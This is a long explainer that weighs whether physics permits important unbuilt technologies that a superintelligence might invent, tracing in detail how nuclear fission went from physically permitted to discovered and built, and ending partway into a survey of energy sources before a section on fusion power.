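# Unbuilt technologies that physics allows, and what they imply about superintelligent invention

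## The argument, its premises and its terms

The laws of physics can allow a technology that does not yet exist because nobody has thought of it or nobody has the tools to make it. Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei that powers reactors and atomic bombs, was one such technology until the late 1930s. Writers on artificial intelligence cite this history when they debate whether the inventions of a superintelligence, a machine that far outthinks the best humans, would startle anyone.

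In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue that the laws that constrain people would constrain a superintelligence too, and that it would be unlikely to overturn the ones already known. Inventions that it optimised against those laws "may end up looking familiar rather than alien". Ted Sanders posted this part separately as *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence; ANI is the narrow kind, such as a chess program). He uses energy as an example. A superintelligence would still have to draw power from the sun, the Earth or the Moon, and Carnot's limit would still cap how much heat its engines could turn into work. Sanders suspects that humans would at least have considered whatever it built, even fusion plants or wireless power. The objection is common enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky and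 Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, list a blunter version in *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "Even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics."

People on the other side accept that physical laws limit invention but deny that they limit it tightly. Yudkowsky replied under Sanders's post that a weaker mind loses by more in domains that are more complicated and less well understood. Nobody, however clever, can beat a short program at tic-tac-toe, he argued, but present-day Russia could easily overrun the whole Earth of the 11th century, even though both sides are human. Another commenter objected that this example gives Russia its entire economy, and that the outcome would be much less obvious if 200 people were sent back with modern knowledge and nothing else. Much of the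 later argument depends on this difference between knowing how to do something and having the industry to do it.

So the two sides disagree about how much of the technology that physics allows has already been explored by humans. The strongest position is the exhaustion claim, that humans have found all or nearly all the important technology that is possible. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why astronomers see no alien civilisations, leans that way in suggesting that technology may have fairly mundane limits. Sanders's position is milder, since humans may have considered an invention without ever managing to build it. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a sceptical paper about runaway machine intelligence, is milder again. It grants that human intelligence need not be near the physical limit, but adds that there is equally little reason to think the limit lies far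 beyond it.

### The five premises

The reply from fission is usually a sentence or two long. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. Physics permits important technologies that nobody has built.
2. Some of them are within reach of present tools and industry, and what is missing is knowledge.
3. A system more capable than humans would find some that people do not foresee.
4. It would turn them into working devices much sooner than people would.
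5. Some of them could matter as much as fission did.

Refuting the exhaustion claim requires only the early items in the list, but concluding that a superintelligence could soon change the world with a technology nobody expected requires all five. Fission was once an important technology that physics permitted and people lacked. It is much weaker evidence about what machines could invent, because human physicists found it.

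Nobody can support the premise about foresight with an example from the future, because any technology a person can name has already been foreseen. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, notes the same problem in arguments about catastrophe, since any route to disaster that people can already describe in detail took no superhuman intelligence to discover. Support for the premise therefore has to come from history. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, just includes "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated" in its list of coming dangers. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, is more careful. It says that a scientist in 1850 would have found it very hard to guess many inventions of the next hundred years, but would not have been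 helpless, since scientists have sometimes worked out that a device was possible decades before engineers could make it.

The argument that a superintelligence would think quickly begins with hardware. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the same *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire about a hundred times a second. If reproducing one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a billion operations a second would give a million spikes a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. This estimate covers only thinking, and new devices also need testing. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would still have to wait for experiments that run at the pace of the physical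 world, and that most of its hypotheses would fail. Nielsen expects such a system to remove many of today's bottlenecks and run into new ones.

### Permitted, reachable, known, built

Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "possible", which covers at least four conditions. A phone or camera memory card illustrates all of them. A large card holds 2 terabytes, or about 17.6 trillion bits, in a storage element 0.6 millimetres on a side.

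A technology is *physically permitted* if no law of nature rules it out, whether or not anyone knows how to make it. Memory cards, for example, were physically permitted in the Stone Age, although no one then knew how to make them.

A technology is *known* once someone has shown that physics permits it, by calculation, by pointing to a natural example, or by a partial demonstration. Very dense data storage was known by 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman gave a lecture that *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* recounts. Feynman estimated that all the books ever written came to about a petabit (10<sup>15</sup> bits), and allowed 100 atoms for each bit. The total, 10<sup>17</sup> atoms, would fill a cube about 1/200 of an inch wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust. Feynman knew the allowance was safe because DNA stores information at about 50 atoms a bit.

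A technology is *reachable* at a given date if someone with the right knowledge could build it using the tools, materials and industry of that date. The memory card was known in 1959, at least in principle, but it was not reachable. Even if someone had brought the drawings back from the future, no factory could have followed them, because chipmakers had not yet developed the machines that now lay down material one atom thick. Factories later became good enough, but nobody recorded when, since a technology can become reachable without anyone noticing.

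A technology is *built* once someone has made it. The card is built. Feynman's speck, which would hold 57 times as much as the card in a cube about a fifth as wide, is known but still unbuilt, and it is unclear whether it is reachable today. According to the supplement, physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed.

A technology can become known before it becomes reachable, or the other way round. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of an automatic computer in the 19th century but could not finish the machine. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke explained in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), in a chapter that the website Fabius Maximus reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), that toolmakers could not yet cut cogs and gears precisely enough. A biographer wrote after Babbage's death that the engine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility for ever.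 In Wells's *The World Set Free*, by contrast, a prehistoric man froze to death on a ledge of coal. If his people had fire, warmth was reachable and he lacked only the knowledge that the black rock burns. The premise that only knowledge is missing concerns cases like his.

The boundary of what is reachable is less sharp than these examples suggest. A group that knew enough could use its tools to make better ones, and repeat the process until it had gone from flint to microchips. The 200 time travellers would know the steps, but completing them would still take a long time. To be a meaningful term, "reachable" has to mean reachable with the industry that exists at the time, without decades of construction first.

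There is also a gap between what physics permits and what anyone could ever bring about on purpose. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a waterfall whose water moves exactly as the water at Niagara Falls did during the last ten minutes. Such a waterfall is physically possible, because Niagara just did it, but it may never be possible to produce it again deliberately. AI Impacts identifies two obstacles. The description "Niagara ten minutes ago" picks out one arrangement of water without specifying where each bit of water goes, and there may be no practical way to work that out. The flow is also chaotic, so even with a fairly detailed specification, a small error at the start would soon make the copy diverge from the original.

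This is a problem for the strongest version of the knowledge premise, held by the physicist David Deutsch. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him as saying that every change in the physical world that natural law does not rule out "is achievable, given the right knowledge". Niagara refutes this on one reading, but on another the obstacle is still missing knowledge, because nobody could collect the position and motion of all that water. Deutsch's own theory nearly settles the matter by definition, since Deutsch (2013), in *The Philosophy of Constructor Theory*, takes possible transformations to be those "that can be caused to happen". "Physically permitted" is a weaker term that leaves open whether anyone could cause the transformation.

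How much this weakens the argument depends on what is to be made. A replay of Niagara has to match the original in every detail, but a machine only has to work, and a vast number of slightly different arrangements of atoms would make a working memory card. AI Impacts similarly thinks that neither obstacle applies to superhuman AI. Still, the example shows that anyone who moves from "no law forbids it" to "someone could make it" has to justify that step. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), an essay on the limits of physics, draws a similar distinction between what natural law forbids, what is possible in theory but impossible in practice, and what is not possible yet because some theory or data is missing. More knowledge can remove only the last of these barriers, which the essay does not count as a fundamental impossibility.

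### Superintelligence and technological maturity

A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Nielsen adds a sensible exception for tasks where humans are already near the ceiling, such as noughts and crosses. AI Impacts' term "superhuman AI" sets a lower bar, requiring human level at virtually all tasks and substantially better performance at some. In AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, "superintelligence" means a mind of arbitrarily high ability that must still obey the laws of physics. Because this last definition already includes that limit, pointing it out is no objection to the five premises unless one also argues that the laws leave little room for new technology.

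*Technological maturity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for having nearly all the control over nature that could feasibly be had. The two sides disagree about how far humanity is from it, and the exhaustion claim amounts to saying that humanity is nearly there. The rogue superintelligence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book comes close to maturity by the end of its story. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, they call the story's particular technologies (such as pulling hydrogen out of stars to fuse it in reactors) speculative, but think it easier to predict that a superintelligence would get near the physical limits somehow. That prediction is about where invention ends up. The premise about speed needs more support, since a machine could take centuries to reach maturity.

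### Two uses of fission

Fission has two roles in this literature that are easy to confuse. One comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from that November, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team assembled in Chicago in 1942. The pile's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. After *n* generations the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of *k*<sup>*n*</sup>, so a tiny change in the pile made an enormous change in its behaviour. The reaction dies away with *k* at 0.9994, but at 1.0006, the value Fermi's pile reached, it doubles about every 1,155 generations, which took two minutes in Chicago.

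Yudkowsky offers this as an "inexact analogy" for an AI whose improvements help it make further improvements. He calls it inexact because a pile repeats the same event, whereas an AI has to invent something new each time. Elsewhere in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he writes that human knowledge already builds on itself "with k > 1". Hanson doubted that a small team or a single machine could race ahead in this way, because most tools depend on a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. One reader complained that the story of the pile established nothing Hanson would have disputed. The complaint seems fair, because the story shows that thresholds exist but gives no reason to expect one in AI.

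In its other role fission is evidence that an important technology can exist unsuspected. This use needs no theory of self-improvement, and someone who agrees with Hanson about the pace of AI can accept it without strain. (A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, puts nuclear weapons to another purpose again. They once seemed unattainable and physics permitted them, so why should superintelligence itself be different?)

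Clarke used fission as evidence in the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprinted. He imagined someone telling a 19th-century scientist that two pieces of uranium 235 do nothing when kept apart but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal when brought together suddenly. The scientist would have called it magic, and around 1890 could have explained exactly why it was nonsense. The wording may be later than 1962, because the reprint includes Clarke's "Third Law", which the University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* dates to the book's 1973 revision. Clarke was writing about forecasters in general, while Nielsen makes nearly the same point about the Hiroshima bomb and connects it with superintelligence. Nielsen argues that new understanding revealed a "latent possibility for immense destruction" that almost nobody had suspected a few decades before, and that a superintelligence would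 probably hasten the discovery of other such possibilities.

Clarke also concluded that no scientist could have predicted the bomb or the reactor, because the vital facts were still undiscovered. This conclusion is less favorable to the argument because, if it is right, even a superintelligence in 1890 would have had to do the experiments rather than rely on better reasoning alone.

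## How nuclear fission went from permitted to used

An atom has a small, dense nucleus of protons and neutrons, surrounded by electrons. Chemical reactions such as burning rearrange the electrons and leave the nuclei unchanged, whereas fission splits the nucleus. Protons repel one another because they are all positively charged, but a short-range nuclear force holds them together. In a nucleus as heavy as uranium's, with 92 protons, the repulsion is nearly strong enough to overcome that force, and one extra neutron can bring enough energy to break the nucleus in two.

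Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, first explained fission by picturing the nucleus as a charged drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, and electric charge weakens that tension. They estimated that the surface tension of a nucleus would fall to zero at around 100 protons, so uranium, with 92, has little left. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it starts to wobble, and if it stretches far enough it divides into two smaller drops.

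Those two pieces then repel each other, and most of the energy released by fission becomes their kinetic energy. Suppose uranium splits into barium (56 protons) and krypton (36 protons), and their centres are about 14.5 femtometres apart when they separate (a femtometre is 10<sup>-15</sup> metres). The repulsion then gives them about 200 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy (1.44 × 56 × 36 ÷ 14.5). Meitner and Frisch checked their own figure of 200 MeV against the measured masses of uranium and the middleweight elements. Under Einstein's E = mc², the mass of a uranium-235 nucleus is equivalent to about 219,000 MeV, so fission releases about 0.09% of it.

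One fission releases about 50 million times as much energy as burning a carbon atom, which gives off about 4 electronvolts. Uranium atoms are about 20 times heavier than carbon atoms, so splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 would give as much heat as burning about 2,500 tonnes of carbon.

Fission also frees neutrons, because heavy nuclei contain a larger share of neutrons than lighter ones and the fragments cannot hold them all. A chain reaction, in which these neutrons split more nuclei, sustains itself when *k* is at least 1, as it was in Fermi's pile. That is hard to achieve because some neutrons escape from the surface and other materials absorb some of the rest. Natural uranium makes it harder because slow neutrons split uranium-235, which is only 0.72% of it, but not uranium-238, which is more than 99%.

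### The reactors at Oklo

Nuclear chain reactions occurred naturally long before people could start them. Parts of a uranium deposit at Oklo, in Gabon, became nuclear reactors about 1,950 million years ago, according to Davis, Gould and Sharapov (2014), in *Oklo reactors and implications for nuclear science*. This was possible because uranium then contained a higher share of uranium-235, which has a half-life of about 710 million years, compared with 4.51 billion for uranium-238. Two billion years ago, there was about 2<sup>2000/710</sup>, or 7, times as much uranium-235 as today, but only about 1.4 times as much uranium-238. Uranium-235 therefore made up about 3.6% of uranium, close to the 3.5% or so to which engineers now enrich it for reactors that use ordinary water.

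The ore also had to be rich in uranium, hold plenty of water to slow neutrons down, and contain few elements that absorb them. Rich ore depended on bacteria, which raised the oxygen content of the atmosphere roughly a hundredfold about 2.2 billion years ago. Oxygen turns uranium into a form that dissolves, so water could carry it and deposit it in concentrated beds. Davis and colleagues put the minimum share of uranium-235 at 3%, and natural uranium fell below that level around 1.75 billion years ago. By that estimate, natural reactors of this kind were possible for less than 500 million years.

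Davis and colleagues give running times for three reactor zones in the Oklo area, ranging from 100,000 to 300,000 years. In at least one zone, the reaction would run for about half an hour, boil away the water that slowed its neutrons, and stop for two and a half hours until water seeped back. Naudet estimated in *The Oklo Phenomenon* that more than 500 tons of uranium took part and released almost 100 billion kilowatt-hours. Over 200,000 years, that is an average of less than 60 kilowatts.

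Physicists came close to predicting this. According to *Natural Nuclear Reactor Oklo and Variation of Fundamental Constants Part 1*, the Soviet physicist Yakov Zeldovich remarked in 1941 that a chain reaction would have been easier a billion years earlier. In 1953 Wetherill and Ingram found traces of neutron-induced fission in ore from the Congo and judged the deposit a quarter of the way to being a reactor. Paul Kuroda calculated in 1956 that a body of wet, pure ore more than a few feet thick could have sustained a chain reaction in the distant past. He checked samples from several places and found no sign of one. Naudet explained that few people took the idea seriously because they expected two billion years of geological upheaval to have destroyed the evidence.

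In June 1972 analysts at a French enrichment plant found a sample with slightly too little uranium-235. They first suspected contamination, but traced the shortfall to ore from Oklo, whose uranium was 0.600% uranium-235 instead of the 0.720% found in every other deposit. The ore also contained fission products, which showed that fission had occurred there naturally. This natural example didn't help anyone discover fission, because people noticed it only when an existing nuclear industry was routinely measuring uranium to a fraction of a percent.

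### Energy without a way to release it

Chemists identified uranium in 1789 and for a century had little use for it beyond colouring glass. The first sign of anything unusual came in 1896, when Henri Becquerel discovered that uranium was radioactive. In 1902 Ernest Rutherford proposed that radioactive atoms disintegrate into other elements (Kragh 2012, *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*). The next year he and the chemist Frederick Soddy estimated that this released at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and possibly a million times as much.

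From then on, scientists knew that atoms held enormous energy. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells imagined atomic power stations and atomic bombs, and had a fictional scientist discover in 1933 how to release the energy. But nobody had a way to get it out faster. Radioactive atoms decay at their own rate whatever anyone does to them, and the particles that physicists fired at nuclei were positively charged, so heavy nuclei repelled them.

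In 1932 James Chadwick identified the neutron, which has no charge and can enter any nucleus. Rutherford nevertheless told a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that he was discussing experiments with proton beams. Some collisions released more energy than the proton had carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right about that method, which has never become a source of power, though popular accounts often use his remark to show how badly an expert can misjudge the future.

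Rutherford may also have been hiding what he thought. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, believes Rutherford saw how neutrons might release nuclear energy and played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapon that could follow. Evidence about private motives is thin, and one reader of the post doubted that an ambitious scientist would behave that way. But Rutherford had known for 30 years how much energy atoms stored, so he was hardly denying that the energy existed.

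Other physicists were doubtful too. Albert Einstein compared the attempt to "shooting in the dark at scarce birds", and Niels Bohr thought the chance of success was remote, according to the Nuclear Museum. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) reports that physicists generally thought a large-scale release of nuclear energy would require the discovery of some new phenomenon. Their forecast was sound, as the phenomenon turned out to be fission, which Fermi noted in 1946 and which none of them had any particular reason to expect.

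The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard took Rutherford's dismissal as a challenge. He read about the speech in *The Times*, whose report also briefly mentioned neutrons, according to ANS's *Anniversary*. He thought of the chain reaction at a London traffic light, either that day or some weeks later. The BBC's *A Point of View* notes that he told the story both ways. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, in a large enough mass one reaction would lead to two, two to four, and so on. He did not know which element might do this or how to look for it.

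The historian Alex Wellerstein, writing on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, found "a germ of rightness" in Szilard's 1934 patent, along with a good deal of confusion. Szilard's main scheme passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium without multiplying them, and it needed a particle made of two neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. A simpler scheme, in which beryllium turned one neutron into two, would have multiplied them but absorbed energy at each step. Szilard mentioned uranium and thorium as possible fuels in an early draft but removed the passage. A commenter on the post thought Wellerstein too harsh, since Rutherford had proposed multiple neutrons as early as 1920. Szilard had still only worked out what a suitable element would have to do, without showing that physics permitted one, and his search for it failed.

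### Fermi and Noddack in 1934

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was probably splitting uranium within months of Szilard's idea. *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92* (Fermi, 1934) describes their neutron source, a small glass tube of radon and beryllium powder that gave about a million neutrons a second. When a nucleus of most elements absorbs a neutron, one of its neutrons later turns into a proton, making it the next element up. Uranium was the heaviest element known, so Fermi hoped to make element 93.

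The irradiated uranium showed at least five kinds of radioactivity, with half-lives from ten seconds to as much as a day. Fermi concentrated on the one with a 13-minute half-life. He mixed the uranium with samples of known elements, separated them chemically, and checked which one carried the 13-minute activity. It was not uranium or any of the heavy elements he tested, down to lead (element 82), so he suggested that the activity might come from element 93, though he wrote that it was "premature to form any definite hypothesis". He did not test the lighter elements, because no known reaction had knocked anything bigger than an alpha particle, which has two protons, out of a nucleus.

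An unlucky coincidence made the mistake more convincing. Segrè, who belonged to the group, recalls in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* that they expected element 93 to behave like rhenium. One of the activities did, but it came from technetium, a lighter element, then undiscovered, that closely resembles rhenium and that fission produces in quantity. Segrè helped discover technetium in molybdenum three years later and still did not connect it with the earlier activity.

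Ida Noddack, a German chemist who had helped to discover rhenium, objected within months that Fermi should have compared the new substance with all the known elements. She added that "it is conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments" (translated in *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split*, 2024). She was describing fission more than four years before it was discovered. According to Segrè, the groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew of her paper, but none acted on it.

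*On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) gives several reasons why Noddack's paper was overlooked. She and her husband had announced element 43 (now called technetium) on evidence that did not hold up, and Segrè later suggested that this had damaged their credibility. Most physicists did not read the journal it appeared in. Pearson thinks Szilard "would surely have pursued it" had he known about the paper. The physicist John Wheeler wondered whether a man would have had a better hearing. Noddack also offered no mechanism and did no experiment, though Segrè thought an experiment would have been quite easy for her.

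### Barium in Berlin

Two other groups took over the uranium problem, one under Irène Joliot-Curie in Paris and the other made up of Lise Meitner, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin. Both kept finding more radioactive substances. By the summer of 1938 the Berlin group had a scheme that included elements up to 96, but it could make the scheme work only by assuming that several nuclei existed in two or three long-lived forms. In Paris, Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić reported a substance that behaved almost exactly like lanthanum (element 57). It was lanthanum, but they could not believe that uranium (element 92) had dropped 35 places down the periodic table.

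Meitner, whose family was Jewish, fled Germany that July. In the autumn Hahn and Strassmann found what they took to be radium. Physicists doubted it, because getting from uranium to radium meant expelling two alpha particles at once. Sime (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, stresses that it was Meitner who urged them, from exile, to test the radium again. Chemists separate radium by adding barium, which behaves similarly and carries the radium along, and then removing the barium. Hahn and Strassmann could separate genuine radium from the barium but not the new substance, because it was itself barium, which has little more than half as many protons as uranium.

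Hahn and Strassmann submitted the result on 22 December 1938, twelve days after Fermi received a Nobel Prize partly for the supposed new elements. They wrote that as chemists they had to accept barium, but that as nuclear chemists "we cannot yet bring ourselves to take such a drastic step". Over Christmas in Sweden, Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the liquid-drop explanation. When Frisch returned to Copenhagen and told Bohr, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what idiots we all have been!" By 16 January Frisch had also put uranium in an ionisation chamber, which registers the electric charge that fast particles leave in a gas, and seen the huge pulses from the fragments. The biologist William Arnold suggested the name "fission", after the division of cells, according to *Nuclear fission* (2026).

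### Could anyone have recognised it sooner?

Segrè thought that fission would have been easy to discover in 1935 if anyone in the three groups had understood what Noddack meant. Pearson agrees that physicists had the means. By 1933 Werner Heisenberg had established, at least roughly, how the energy of nuclei varies with their size, so a physicist could have worked out that splitting uranium would release about 200 MeV and some spare neutrons. Nobody seems to have done this calculation. Frisch's experiment of January 1939 would have been no harder to perform in 1935.

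Fermi's group narrowly missed discovering fission. They put uranium in front of an ionisation chamber to look for unusual alpha particles and covered the uranium with thin aluminium foil to block the ordinary ones, but the foil also stopped the fission fragments. A group in Zurich reportedly saw the large pulses that fragments produce and blamed the detector. In 1936 Strassmann thought he had found barium in irradiated uranium, and Meitner told him to throw the result away.

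These near misses weaken the claim that the discovery would have been easy. The evidence appeared more than once, and people explained it away. Segrè admitted that his own group might not have understood the pulses if it had seen them. Physicists also had what looked like a proof that fission could not happen. George Gamow's 1928 theory of alpha decay gives the chance that a fragment will get through the electrical barrier around a nucleus, and that chance drops steeply as the fragment gets bigger. Pearson reports that, under this theory, a uranium nucleus is 10<sup>-453</sup> times as likely to split evenly as to eject an alpha particle.

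Gamow's formula was sound, but physicists combined it with a wrong picture of the nucleus. They assumed that a neutron struck one small cluster inside the nucleus and knocked it out while the rest stayed still. In 1936 Bohr proposed instead that the neutron shares its energy with the whole nucleus, and Meitner and Frisch relied on that idea. A full explanation of fission in 1934 would therefore have required theory that did not yet exist. But fission could be detected without that theory. Hahn and Strassmann identified the barium by chemistry alone, while they still believed that physics ruled it out.

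Sime puts more of the blame on the chemists. They assumed that elements beyond uranium would resemble metals such as rhenium and osmium, but these elements actually resemble the rare earths. As long as leading chemists were sure they had found new heavy elements, physicists saw no pressing reason to question their theory. Pearson, replying in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission* (2015), doubts that correct chemistry would have been enough, since Fermi had also disregarded a warning sign, the large number of half-lives.

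Hindsight distorts this question even for people who were there. Shortly before fission became known, Wheeler's student Katharine Way found that the equations for a liquid-drop nucleus had no solution when a heavy nucleus spun too fast. In the 1970s, Wheeler recalled that the model's predictions about magnetism were also wrong, so they had concluded that it did not apply there. In his autobiography 20 years later, he wrote that they might have thought of fission if they had followed her lead, and placed the opportunity "several years" before the discovery. Shells and Pebbles' *The Discovery of Fission and Katharine Way* (2025) shows that the work dates from about 1938 and suggests that Wheeler had begun to confuse Way's case with Noddack's. Wheeler had a painful reason to dwell on the delay. His brother died in Italy in late 1944, and Wheeler believed that an earlier bomb might have ended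 the war in time to save him.

It seems possible that scientists could have recognized fission in 1935, and rather likely that they would have in 1936 or 1937 if a single good laboratory had tested Noddack's suggestion. Recognizing it would have required a chemist willing to look for barium or a physicist willing to remove the foil covering the uranium.

Pearson calls the timing of fission's discovery one of the great what-ifs of history. He writes that discovery two years earlier might have brought nuclear weapons into the Second World War sooner, or fear of the weapon might have prevented the war and left the Nazis in power, or each side might have attacked the other's laboratories at once. Wheeler considered it a blessing that physicists had missed fission, since Germany might have got the bomb first. These guesses tend to leave out the years needed to build a bomb. At the historical pace,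 a discovery in 1935 would have led to a bomb in late 1941 or 1942, but that pace depended on wartime budgets, which no government was offering in 1935.

### From the laboratory to the bomb

In January 1939, physicists did not yet know whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. When asked about the chance, Fermi replied "Nuts!" and explained that he meant a remote possibility, about 10%. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, recounts the exchange and the physicist Isidor Rabi's objection that 10% was not remote. Fermi knew more about neutrons than almost anyone, but nobody had yet counted those released by fission. Experimenters did so within months. In *Enrico Fermi and Uranium Fission*, Hahn recalled that scientists understood from then on what might follow.

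Szilard already had the framework, and he and Fermi built the first reactor. Natural uranium no longer contains enough uranium-235 to sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water, as it did at Oklo, so they used graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons. The reactor needed hundreds of tonnes of very pure graphite and tens of tonnes of uranium, and it first ran on 2 December 1942. The bomb required new factories. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build it, at more than $20 billion in 2023 money. The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

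That same year Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer, had told President Truman, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives" (Digital History, *Decision Making*). Nielsen notes that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. He had also run the navy's Bureau of Ordnance. In a later passage that Quotewise reproduces, Leahy attributed his error to his long experience with naval explosives.

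That explanation is convincing, because all the explosives Leahy knew worked by chemistry. A molecule of TNT releases about 10 electronvolts, by Wellerstein's figure, and a uranium nucleus releases 20 million times as much, so experience with chemical explosives was no guide to fission. But Leahy's mistake is weaker evidence about foresight than it seems, because he had failed to absorb what other people already knew, which is a much more common problem than failing to foresee a discovery. Rutherford spoke of moonshine before anyone knew about fission, whereas by the time Leahy spoke, the basic physics had been in the journals for six years and reactors had been running for more than two.

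### How long was the delay?

How long fission went undiscovered depends on the starting date, though people who cite it as a warning often imply that it was a long time.

| Starting point | Date | Time until December 1938 | What people still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural reactors at Oklo | 1,950 million years ago | About 2 billion years | Everything, since there were no people |
| Identification of uranium | 1789 | 149 years | Any knowledge of radioactivity or nuclei |
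| Rutherford and Soddy's energy estimate | 1903 | 35 years | A means of getting into a heavy nucleus |
| Identification of the neutron | February 1932 | Under 7 years | Experiments on uranium |
| Fermi's first report on uranium | May 1934 | 4 years 7 months | The right interpretation |
| Segrè's date for an easy discovery | 1935 | Under 4 years | The right interpretation |

The first reactor came three years and eleven months after the discovery, and the first bomb test about six and a half years after it. Most of that time went on measurement, materials and factories, as interpretation was no longer the obstacle.

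The two-billion-year figure is correct but nearly useless, because it would apply equally to anything else physics has always allowed. A better measure is the discovery lag, the time between when a technology became reachable and when someone discovered it. Splitting uranium became reachable before 1932. Fermi's neutron source was a glass tube of radon and beryllium. Chemists had isolated beryllium in 1828, and by the 1910s a few laboratories owned about a gram of radium, which gives off radon. Someone who knew what to do could probably have split uranium then and found the barium this produced by ordinary chemistry, so the discovery lag was perhaps 25 years. Reactors and bombs had shorter lags because they also needed industry and so became reachable later.

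Unlike Clarke's scientist of 1890, a physicist in 1935 could have worked out fission from published papers. Better thinking would most clearly have saved the last three or four years before fission was discovered, and it might have saved more. Rutherford suggested in 1920 that a neutral particle existed, but Chadwick did not identify it until 1932, although laboratories already had the materials needed to make neutrons.

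## Technologies that physics allows and nobody has built

Anyone who argues that physics permits important unbuilt technologies has to show that they are possible, by giving a natural example, a calculation from known laws, or a partial demonstration.

A natural example is the strongest evidence that physics allows a process, because nothing that happens can break the laws of nature, but it is weaker evidence that people can engineer it. The Sun shows that fusing hydrogen releases energy, but its fusion takes place under the weight of 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilograms of gas. Even the Sun's centre yields only a few hundred watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap. A fusion power station could not copy those conditions, and if it did, it would produce too little power for its size to be useful.

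Physicists can calculate how a device would work even if nature never produced one. How far to trust the calculation depends on how thoroughly they have tested the laws involved and on how many parts must work together. A satellite's orbit can be calculated with great confidence. The designer of a machine with a billion parts may get each part right but overlook how two of them interact. A generous safety margin helps because it covers some of the errors the designer missed. Oversights can also make possible things look impossible, as they did with fission.

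A partial demonstration catches many such oversights because real materials show effects that nobody modelled. The complete device might still fail at full size or cost too much.

### Energy from matter

Einstein's E = mc² sets the upper limit on the energy in any fuel. One kilogram of matter is equivalent to about 90,000 terajoules (a terajoule is 10<sup>12</sup> joules), so completely converting about seven tonnes of matter a year would supply all the energy humanity uses. Existing technology releases only a small fraction of the energy in its fuel's mass.

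| Process | Share of mass turned into energy | Terajoules per kilogram | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning carbon | 0.00000001% | 0.000009 | Everywhere |
| Fission of uranium-235 | 0.09% | 80 | Power stations, ships and bombs |
| Fusion of hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | 640 | None; bombs and experiments fuse heavier forms of hydrogen |
| Matter falling into a black hole | 5.7% to 42% | 5,100 to 38,000 | None |
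| Annihilation of matter with antimatter | 100% | 90,000 | Medical scanners and physics experiments, but not as a power source |

The figure for burning includes the mass of the oxygen as well as the carbon. The figure for fusion is for ordinary hydrogen, which the Sun fuses. Designers of fusion power stations prefer deuterium and tritium, two heavier forms of hydrogen that fuse more easily but turn only 0.38% of their mass into energy.

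Gas that spirals towards a black hole heats up and radiates part of its mass as energy before it falls in. According to general relativity, that part is 5.7% (1 − √(8/9)) if the hole does not rotate and 42% (1 − 1/√3) if it spins as fast as it can. Astronomers see this process in quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. But the nearest known black hole is about 1,500 light years away, and nobody has a practical design for a power station that would use one.

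Antimatter could store energy but not supply it, because there is no natural stock to mine and making it takes at least as much energy as annihilating it releases. Laboratories have made only billionths of a gram of antiprotons.

The lower rows of the table therefore resemble Rutherford and Soddy's 1903 estimate in that they show that the energy exists but not how to release it for human use. Fusion is much further along.

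### Fusion power

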